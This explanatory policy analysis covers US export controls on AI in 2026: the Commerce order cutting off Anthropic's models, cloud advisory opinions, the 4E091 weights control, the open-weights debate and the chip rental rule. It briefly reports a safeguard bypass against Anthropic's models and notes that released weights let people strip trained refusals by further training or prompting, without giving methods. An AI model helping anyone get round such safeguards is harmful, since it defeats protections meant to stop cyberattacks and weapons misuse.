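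A third letter, on June 30, lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company said the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models and to report any serious bypass quickly. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode so that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality, which could make it easier to obey a similar order without cutting off all users.

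### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions, one on emerging technology and one on military intelligence. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and authorizes interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" essential to national security, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

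Four House members, two from each party, questioned this ground within a week. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that, on their reading, the statute requires before officials name an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that is-informed letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications do. That may be right about letters in general, but it does not obviously answer the members' question about the conditions Congress attached to this particular power.

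The military-intelligence provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific transfers of any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Critics point out that Lutnick used a rule about a few countries to impose a worldwide restriction. The government can reasonably reply that an intelligence officer could open an account from Lisbon under a Portuguese name, so a ban on users who say they are in China would stop very few spies. That doesn't explain why the order had to cover Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whose identities the company knew.

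Earlier is-informed letters were narrower. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to require licenses for selling chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). In April 2025 one such letter restricted exports of NVIDIA's H20 chip to all of China. NVIDIA took a $5.5 billion charge, and the only public record was the company's securities filing, according to the National Law Review. Those letters were also secret and costly, but nobody doubted that shipping a chip to China is an export. The military-intelligence provision applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, so it cannot make any other activity count as one of these.

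### The advisory opinions

BIS has answered close versions of this question three times, each time in favor of the cloud companies.

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about renting out computing capacity over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that the service is not subject to the export regulations, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider does not have to ask for the customer's nationality and does not become the exporter of whatever the customer's programs produce. An export would occur only if the provider also sent controlled software or non-public manuals.

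In the second opinion, from January 2011, BIS concluded that a cloud provider does not make a deemed export when a foreign IT administrator handles a customer's controlled data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data.

The third opinion is the closest to a hosted model. A company wanted to let foreign customers use finished software on its servers instead of downloading it. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS found "no export of software", because the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. DeButts (2014), writing for a law firm's technology blog, thought this completed the guidance on how such companies could serve foreign customers without export authorization. All three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, and Mayer Brown reported that companies had widely relied on them.

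A person using Fable 5 is in much the same position as the storefront's customers because neither receives a copy of the program. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites BIS's 2016 explanation that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it.

The government could respond that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software does, because of distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude. But the same essay points out that a skilled engineer can work backward from object code to something like the source code, and the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports anyway. The comparison isn't perfect, since distillation may be far more practical than reverse engineering. Still, the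 risk justifies at most a limit on bulk querying, because someone who asks ten questions doesn't get enough answers to copy the model.

### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the export regulations. On June 30 Mayer Brown described the bill as pending. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both argue that Congress would hardly need to grant this power if BIS already had it.

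This is decent evidence of how the House understood the law, but a vote by one chamber in 2026 cannot settle the meaning of a 2018 statute, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power they think already exists. The bill would also leave part of the dispute open. It concerns remote access to items subject to the regulations, so Commerce would still have to establish that a model is such an item.

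It is also uncertain whether a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, is controlled technology. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated one that way. The regulations' definition of technology does contain the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996. The usual way to make an item's status clear is to put it on the control list. The Biden administration did this for the weights of advanced models in a rule that BIS later stopped enforcing, but the June letter did not rely on that entry.

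### The best case for the government

The advisory opinions are weaker authority than they first appear, because BIS wrote them for particular companies on stated facts. BIS warned in the 2009 opinion that any deviation from those facts may change the result. The customer in that case brought its own data, and the provider could not see which application it was running. A hosted model's supplier, by contrast, provides the most valuable part, the model, and can read the prompts. Nixon Peabody (2011), another law firm, observed that the first opinions covered only a limited range of situations. In the 2014 opinion, BIS conceded that there "may be export of technology" even though there was no export of software.

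The bureau's distinction between using and downloading software can also seem artificial. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gave the example of a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server. Apart from a slight lag, he uses it exactly as he would a copy on his own hard drive. If export law is meant to keep a capability from an adversary, the program's location should not matter much.

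Rozenshtein offers a more promising argument, which treats the model's answers as the export instead of the model itself. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for the development or use of items they cover, such as software for conducting cyberattacks. If a model writes working instructions for such software and sends them to someone in Minsk, information has crossed a border even if the model has not. A complete ban on foreign use would then be a precaution, because blocking foreign users may be the only sure way to stop those answers from reaching them if a company's filters cannot do so reliably.

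Lutnick's letter, however, restricted the two models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop or use. Harvard Law Review also objects that banning answers nobody has yet requested amounts to banning potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. Mayer Brown adds, as a smaller point, that the regulations cover information "required" for such an item, while the statute uses "necessary".

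The argument about answers seems strong enough to support a narrower order, such as one requiring a license before a model gives foreign users working attack code, but it is a poor basis for stopping a nurse in Madrid from using Fable 5 to shorten an email. Given the letter's wording, the companies probably have the better position, though a judge inclined to defer to the government on national security might disagree.

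According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have invoked an exception in the regulations for software in wide circulation. Anthropic had not given anyone a copy, so this argument works best if using a model counts as receiving it, which is the government's own premise. If hundreds of millions of people had received Fable 5, the government would have difficulty denying that it was in wide circulation. The argument would not help with Mythos 5, which few organizations had.

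### Three hard cases

The table applies three readings of the export rules to particular users. Under the first, using a model transfers the model to the user. Under the second, using a model is a service and not an export. Under the third, only certain answers from the model count as technology.

| | Use transfers the model | Use is a service | Some answers are technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Indian analyst on a work visa in Chicago asks a question | Deemed export to India | No export | Deemed export only if the answer contains controlled technology |
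| A US company's employee in Canada asks a question | Export to Canada, even if she is American | No export | Export only if the answer contains controlled technology |
| An American in Chicago emails the answer to Canada | No transfer of the model | The host is not the exporter; the sender must follow the ordinary rules | The sender exports any controlled technology in the answer |

The analyst in Chicago works for a customer. If she worked at Anthropic and handled the weights directly, even critics of the order would probably agree that she had received technology. The government's case is strongest for such employees, but Rozenshtein warned that controlling their access could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that the June 26 letter named deemed exports and exempted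 Anthropic's foreign staff. The department would not have needed to exempt them unless it thought their access required a license.

The broad reading departs far from the stated reason for the order. Under it, the employee in Canada needs a license only because somebody else might pretend to be her, even though Canada is not one of the countries in the military-intelligence provision, her employer is American, and she may be American too.

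The broad reading fails most clearly in the email case, where a user forwards a model's answer. An order addressed to Anthropic about its models doesn't cover that user, yet a foreign intelligence service with one helpful American contact could get every answer it wanted this way. Ordinary export law covers the email if the text is controlled technology. The reading based on answers therefore covers only the transfers that matter. It is also very hard to enforce, since most people who forward a model's answer don't know how to classify it under the export regulations.

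The 2009 opinion describes another route that avoids the dispute about exports. Under section 744.6, as BIS then explained it, an American company needed a license for any service it knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere, even if the service was not subject to the regulations. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability that the service would be used this way. The cloud provider that had asked for the opinion couldn't see what its customers were running, so the rule rarely affected it. A company that retains prompts for 30 days is much more likely to know. This approach targets a harmful use by a particular customer instead of all foreign nationals, but it works only after the company has noticed signs of that use.

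### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 in the federal court in Washington, DC (No. 1:26-cv-02225). It asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and operating its product, and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export statute.

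The company also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from the president's emergency economic powers. This looks like the weaker argument, because that protection is in the sanctions statute and Lutnick had relied on export law. The argument about exceeding the export statute directly concerns whether using a model is an export.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. With the order Legion wanted vacated already gone, the government could argue that the case was moot. Legion could respond that officials might impose the same order again. A court could rule either way on mootness without deciding what counts as an export.

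The export controls lasted only 18 days, which would have made it difficult for any plaintiff to get a ruling in time. In a separate dispute, Anthropic sued on March 9 over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and a judge temporarily blocked that designation 17 days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). That is quick for a federal court. The law is also less favorable to plaintiffs challenging export controls. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency, so a plaintiff generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

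Anthropic had the clearest standing to sue over the export order but negotiated instead. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also find cooperation faster than litigation. Cooperating makes sense for a company losing customers every day, but if every company does so, the government can keep using a power that no court has examined.

### Speed, precision and cost

The order took effect three days after the models' release, with no rulemaking and no notice in the Federal Register. A government would want to act this quickly if a model were helping people attack hospitals. Restoring access took 14 days for the approved American organizations and 19 for the general public, even though both sides wanted a quick settlement.

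The order was also very imprecise. It concerned foreigners but cut off every American customer too, including people who used the models to find and repair flaws. Anthropic chose the full shutdown, but it is hard to see what else it could have done by that evening. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, concluded that a measure meant to prevent cyberattacks had hurt cyber defenders. Chatham House reported that the European Union had won an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days.

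The security benefit is harder to judge. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said that evaluating models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another Commerce Department office. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that summary is fair, the case for an emergency is weaker. But the reported bypass had largely stopped working by the end of June, and if Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to act when asked, the order achieved what a request had not. The published evidence doesn't show which account is correct.

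The lasting harm to foreign customers may be knowing that they could lose access again. The National Law Review reported that at the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that overly strict controls lead buyers to accept inferior alternatives and other countries to develop them. The Congressional Research Service found reports of renewed efforts abroad to rely less on American technology. These are signs of intent, and there is much less evidence that many customers left.

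The government could in principle have chosen a less drastic remedy, such as ordering Anthropic to block the reported technique within a week or to suspend security-related requests until it had. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no trusted process for choosing such proportionate measures. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed part of one, a scale that would score each bypass by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Companies that sell models have an interest in a scale that rates most bypasses as minor, but even with an imperfect scale, both sides would have had to state what they disagreed about.

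Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of ..." if they ignore the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also called the June controls a step toward objective standards across the government. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could start by publishing technical thresholds in a temporary category of the control list, so developers would know in advance which models concern it. Companies could then tell whether a model is a controlled item, but Congress or a court would still have to decide whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model.

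## Controls on transferring and publishing weights

Sending model weights abroad is an export, whether or not giving foreign users access to a hosted model is one. Yet the United States has written only one export control specifically for weights. It never enforced that control, then deleted it in November 2026.

### What changes when a copy leaves

A model's weights are numbers stored in a file. At one byte each, two trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. In its 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that a terrorist group with one copy could gain permanent access to everything the model can do. Ordinary computer equipment can store and copy the file, so a single diversion could spread it worldwide.

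A developer's safeguards mostly stop working once the model's weights are transferred or published. Filters that screen requests run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the weights. The model keeps the refusals it was trained to give, but people can get around them with further training or clever prompts, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). A regulator can't rely on cloud companies to step in either because, as Ansari notes, controls that work through a provider become less effective once people run the model on their own machines.

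A limited release of model weights can quickly become public. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing and altering the model. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. The leaked copy carried a watermark, which can help trace a leak but can't recover the weights.

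### Private transfer, theft and publication

In a private transfer, the developer sends the weights to a recipient it has chosen, such as a ministry or a cloud company. A license requirement suits this case well because somebody has to apply, and officials can set terms before the transfer, such as requiring particular security measures or forbidding the recipient to pass the weights on.

Thieves don't apply for export licenses, so licensing helps prevent theft only indirectly, by keeping weights out of badly defended data centers. Prosecutors can charge a thief they catch under hacking and trade secret laws, and a thief who sends the weights abroad may also break export law, but a conviction doesn't recover the weights. Rules against theft therefore have to bind the developer. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to guard their weights, and the FRONTIER Act would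 require developers to report a theft.

Publication is the hardest of these for export law to control. The US regulations mostly exclude published software and technology, and they treat something as published once the public can get it and share it without restriction. A developer could therefore post its weights publicly without a license, even if it would need one to send them to a single university in Brazil. If the government closed that gap, a developer would probably sue under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code as speech. It is unclear whether that protection extends to model weights, which are numbers that no human can read.

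### Classification 4E091

BIS wrote its control on weights into the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which is better known for its national quotas on chips. The new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered the "parameters" of a model, meaning any values it learned during training, if the model met these conditions:

- Nobody had published the weights.
- Training had used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.
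- Training had used at least as many operations as it would take to match the best published model.

BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's ability and conceded that better measures might appear. It set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. At the time, it knew of no open model above that threshold.

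The comparison with open models followed from the same reasoning. An adversary has no reason to steal a closed model if it can download a better one. Let *C* be the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. The effective threshold was then

*T* = max(10<sup>26</sup>, *C*)

so it rose whenever someone published a sufficiently strong model, without BIS having to do anything. Exporters could classify their own models or ask the government for guidance.

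BIS also had to decide what to do about someone who takes an open model and trains it further in private. The result stayed outside the control if the extra training used no more than

*A* = max(2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, *C*/4)

operations. The second figure takes over once *C* exceeds 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

Exporting controlled weights to any country required a license. BIS would presume approval for 18 allied destinations, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, and denial everywhere else. An exception let companies headquartered in those places or the United States receive weights without a license if they took specified security measures, except in Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.

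Suppose an American developer uses 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for initial training and another 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> for fine-tuning, a total of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and keeps the weights private. If matching the best open model would take 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, then *T* is 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the developer's model is controlled.

The developer now wants to install the model in a bank's data center in São Paulo. If the bank is Brazilian, the developer needs a license and should expect a refusal. If the bank is German and has the required security, an exception lets the developer send the weights there without a license. If the Brazilian bank takes delivery at a subsidiary in Frankfurt, the exception doesn't apply, because it depends on where the parent company is headquartered. The developer has to apply for a license, though BIS would presume approval because the destination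 is Germany.

A year later a Chinese laboratory publishes a model that would take 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match. *T* rises to 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the American model falls below it, so the developer can now send the weights to the Brazilian bank. The allowance for further training rises to 10<sup>26</sup>. An American contractor could add 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of private training to the Chinese model and send the bank the result without a license under 4E091.

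The control also extended to models trained abroad. If a French company trained a closed model of this size in Sweden on chips subject to US export rules, the weights became subject to those rules too, even if no American had worked on the model. The company could use the exception to put the weights in its own data center in Kenya, but it needed the US government's permission to sell a copy to a Kenyan telephone company. Retraining the model later on uncontrolled chips would not have removed the control.

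Foreign customers can also train a model inside the United States and then export the weights. BIS therefore told cloud companies to treat a large training job as a warning sign if the customer's parent company was headquartered outside the allied countries, and to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights.

The rule was much more lenient than the June 2026 order against Anthropic in two respects. It placed no new restriction on using a model through an app or an API, and it did not require a license for foreign employees of American or allied companies to work with the weights.

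*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exclusion for published weights left the control covering only a narrow class of models. BIS had judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because open models were weaker than the best closed ones. That was reasonable in January 2025, but the rule included no plan for when it stopped being true. A stronger open model would have loosened the control on closed models without adding any restriction on open ones.

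### What covers weights now

No exporter ever had to comply with 4E091. Compliance was due to begin on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce any of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. In July the National Law Review warned that the government could revive the control on weights without notice or a comment period. A company that kept advanced weights abroad therefore risked becoming subject to the control if officials reversed their decision.

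On November 19, 2026, BIS formally removed the rule on weights trained abroad, the exception for allied companies, and 4E091, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS kept the worldwide reach of its separate rule on foreign-made chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most of the November rule concerns renting out computing power.

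No entry on the control list now mentions weights. Like most American products, unpublished weights in the United States probably still fall under the export regulations, in their case as software or technology. If so, a developer needs a license to send them to a comprehensively embargoed country such as North Korea, to a blacklisted company, or to anyone it knows will use them in a weapons program. It ordinarily doesn't need one to send them to other recipients, such as a bank in Brazil.

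BIS can still change that for a single company with an is-informed letter, as it did with Anthropic. It can also attach conditions to chip exports. In January 2026 it agreed to consider exports of NVIDIA H200-class chips to China case by case. One condition was that cloud companies receiving the chips promise not to transfer weights trained on them, the National Law Review reported. For most destinations, though, the written rules restrict advanced chips more tightly than the frontier models trained on them.

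### The dispute over open weights

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, studied whether the government should restrict open weights. NTIA considered their marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and other technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. BIS cited the report when it exempted open weights a few months later.

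By the summer of 2026 the argument had become much more heated, mostly because of China. Some administration officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table." An essay in Lawfare reported that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

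#### How much risk a release adds

The answer depends on how far open models trail closed ones, and the estimates vary:

| Estimate | What it found |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research institute, October 2025 | Open models about 3 months behind on average, on an index combining many benchmarks |
| US government evaluators, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier |
| US government evaluators, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about 6 months earlier |
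| A coding leaderboard, July 2026 | Kimi K3 ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 |

The National Law Review reported the three results from 2026. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, promised to publish the model's weights by July 27. One coding leaderboard is weak evidence about a model's other abilities, and developers can train toward public benchmarks, so the government's estimates are probably the better guide. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, puts the performance gap at about 15%, which is hard to convert into months. None of these figures supports the old assumption that open models are years behind.

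Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws in April 2026. If downloadable models lag by six to eight months, one would have similar skill between October and December. The lag for hacking ability could be shorter or longer than this average, but it is roughly the time defenders have to fix such flaws.

A developer can test how much risk its own release would add. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. This is a good test because it imitates what an attacker would do, but it depends on the company's skill and honesty, and attackers may discover better methods after the weights are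 published.

The case for a license also weakens when attackers can already use other models. In the earlier hypothetical licensing example, holding back open weights was worthwhile if a dangerous release did more than about six times as much harm as a needless delay. If attackers could do 90% of that harm with a model already in circulation, the license would prevent only the other 10%, and the threshold would rise to about 61 times. A license therefore makes much more sense for the first open model to reach a dangerous ability than for later ones.

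#### Whether the harm is permanent

Almost everyone agrees that publishing weights is irreversible, but people disagree about how much this matters. An old hacking model becomes less useful as people fix the flaws it can find, whereas instructions for making a pathogen may remain dangerous for decades.

Developers may also be able to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute removed material about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted further training on such material for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). However, they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, and they were much smaller than frontier models. The method is also harder to apply to hacking, because much of what an attacker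 needs to know is ordinary programming.

A less burdensome precaution is for the developer to host a model for some months before publishing its weights. During that time, the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts, although attackers may hold back their best ideas until the weights are public and they can work unobserved.

#### Who gains power

Supporters of open weights argue that without them a few companies, and the governments that can give those companies orders, would control a technology everyone needs. The June shutdown made this argument much stronger, because a hospital that had downloaded a model could have kept using it no matter what the US government told the developer.

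Publishing weights spreads power less widely than its supporters sometimes suggest. A model with two trillion weights at one byte each needs 25 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights. A bank can afford that, but most individuals would have to rent the machines or pay somebody to host the model.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes a different objection, arguing that open weights discourage investment in frontier models and will end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure, or "full AI communism." Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that both claims are based on a misunderstanding of how markets create value, and that they steer policymakers toward the wrong tools against misuse. The investment claim is worth taking seriously, because a company can't easily recover the cost of training if competitors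 sell the same model for the price of electricity. The prediction about the state requires several further steps, and a market with many competing hosts could just as well move away from state provision.

#### Research and defense

When BIS exempted open weights, it said that they let small groups study a model's safety or build defenses against cyberattacks, let governments examine the model for themselves, and let small companies make products that large developers would neglect. Many of the leading translation applications came from small firms using open models. Truth on the Market adds that an ample supply of open models helps defensive tools spread.

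A developer could instead share weights privately with approved researchers, which would preserve some of these benefits at less risk. But the developer would then choose who can scrutinize its model, and the weights could still leak, as LLaMA's did. Attackers also benefit from anything that makes research easier, and the argument that releasing weights helps defenders is much weaker in biology, where vaccines take far longer to produce than software patches.

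#### What rival countries release

The hardest argument for supporters of restrictions to answer is that a ban would merely give the market to China. According to an essay in Just Security, ending American open-weight development would shift the world toward Chinese models without slowing China down. Much of that shift has already happened. In mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, according to the National Law Review. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights.

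The US government could forbid American companies to host Chinese models, but a criminal in another country could still download them. Requiring licenses for American open models wouldn't prevent those downloads. According to another essay in Just Security, it would also force developers to check their users' identities, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidate is the supply of chips to foreign laboratories, since it affects which models exist to be published.

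China may also restrict its own companies. In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The thresholds for large models include 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, two trillion weights and a place in the world's top ten. Some use through apps and APIs would remain unrestricted, much as under 4E091. If Beijing adopts the rules and treats publication as an export, the claim that somebody else will release an equally strong model anyway becomes much less certain.

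Together, these arguments are too weak to justify a general ban on open weights. They better support testing a model before release when it would clearly exceed every existing open model, particularly in biology, where a delay by one country is also most likely to help if few others can match the model. Tech Policy Press opposes bans but supports a broader requirement that open-weight developers reduce foreseeable risks, as closed developers do.

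### Terms that developers attach

Developers can set their own conditions in the copyright license that accompanies open weights. Meta's license for its Llama models required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, which Meta could refuse. Users were counted as of the model's release date, so a company that passed the limit later could keep using the model. Meta also banned uses such as weapons development and espionage, and for Llama 4 it withheld rights from individuals and companies based in the European Union.

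Other terms are milder. Under Moonshot's license for its earlier Kimi K2 model, companies had to display the model's name in products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, which lets people do almost anything with the weights as long as they keep the copyright notice.

A user ceiling is fairly easy to enforce, because few companies have 700 million users and all of them have lawyers and assets. Bans on harmful use are harder to enforce, because they are aimed at people who have no reputation to protect and little reason to read the license. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta said its terms forbade this, but could do very little about it.

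The legal basis for enforcing a license on weights is also uncertain. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the author of free software could use copyright law against someone who ignored the license's conditions. That helps a developer only if copyright protects weights. It may not, because US law requires a human author and an algorithm sets the weights' values. Without copyright, the license may be only a contract, which binds the people who accepted it. Someone who got the weights from a third party may not have done so.

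### Lighter duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places fewer requirements on providers of open general-purpose models. They don't have to prepare the technical documentation that the law otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

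To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licenses that cap the number of users or ban commercial use, so Llama's would probably not qualify. The guidelines still allow narrow safety restrictions.

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, for which the training compute threshold is a tenth of the one in 4E091, so developers who publish the weights of such models have the same legal duties as those who keep them closed. The EU's voluntary code of practice sensibly doesn't require signatories to protect weights they have published, or the weights of a closed model less capable than one already available for download.

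The Commission's power to request a withdrawal or recall would have little effect on open weights. The developer can take down its own download page and ask other websites to remove their copies, but people who already have the weights can keep running them.

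## Controls on renting out computing power

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not legally buy NVIDIA's best chips could rent time on them in Malaysia. Export law restricted the hardware, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said since 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for many of these arrangements.

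### The gap left by the 2023 rule

In October 2023, BIS began requiring a license for advanced chips going to almost any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The same applied if the entity's ultimate parent company was headquartered there.

The words "for an entity" also left a loophole for rentals. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 chips, keeps them in its own building and rents all of them to a company from Shenzhen. The chips could be "for" the operator, which owns and runs them, or "for" the Shenzhen company, which is the only user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly cover rentals. Chinese companies therefore appeared to be free to rent chips they could not buy.

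BIS's later statements didn't settle the matter. In May 2025 it said that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains AI models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Exporters have to investigate red flags, so BIS apparently did not think such rentals were always unlawful. In June 2026 it confirmed that the license requirement for chips "for" Chinese companies still applied, even though it had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. But it told genuine data center operators that this guidance did not require them to stop using the chips they had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

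There is little evidence of how much computing power Chinese companies rented. National Law Review says Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. In January 2025, chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years. That was roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of the growth to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and other Chinese companies, and said ByteDance was also a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds.

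These are one analyst's remarks from almost two years ago, and import figures include both chips that operators rented out and chips that smugglers sent on to China, without separating them. The remarks are decent evidence that the rental business was large, but they don't show how much of it the new rule will stop.

### What the November 2026 rule covers

BIS issued the new rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS (2026) said the rule's purpose was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the hardware restrictions. BIS also said, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took this as a sign that agencies had disagreed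 about whether to issue the rule.

The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any foreign country if the sender knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The requirement also covers computing power for companies with an ultimate parent there. None of the usual license exceptions applies, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

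The rule covers the chips in control list entry 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and the computers and servers that contain those chips. It also covers related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster. US export rules often exempt foreign-made products if only a small share of their content comes from the United States. BIS removed that exemption here, so a server assembled in Mexico around a covered American chip needs a license whenever the chip itself would.

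#### How much computing power triggers the rule

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758. A data center that provides covered companies with 757 H100s is therefore below the trigger, and one that provides 758 is above it. National Law Review worked out the equivalents for newer hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the trigger |
|---|---|---|
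| NVIDIA H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
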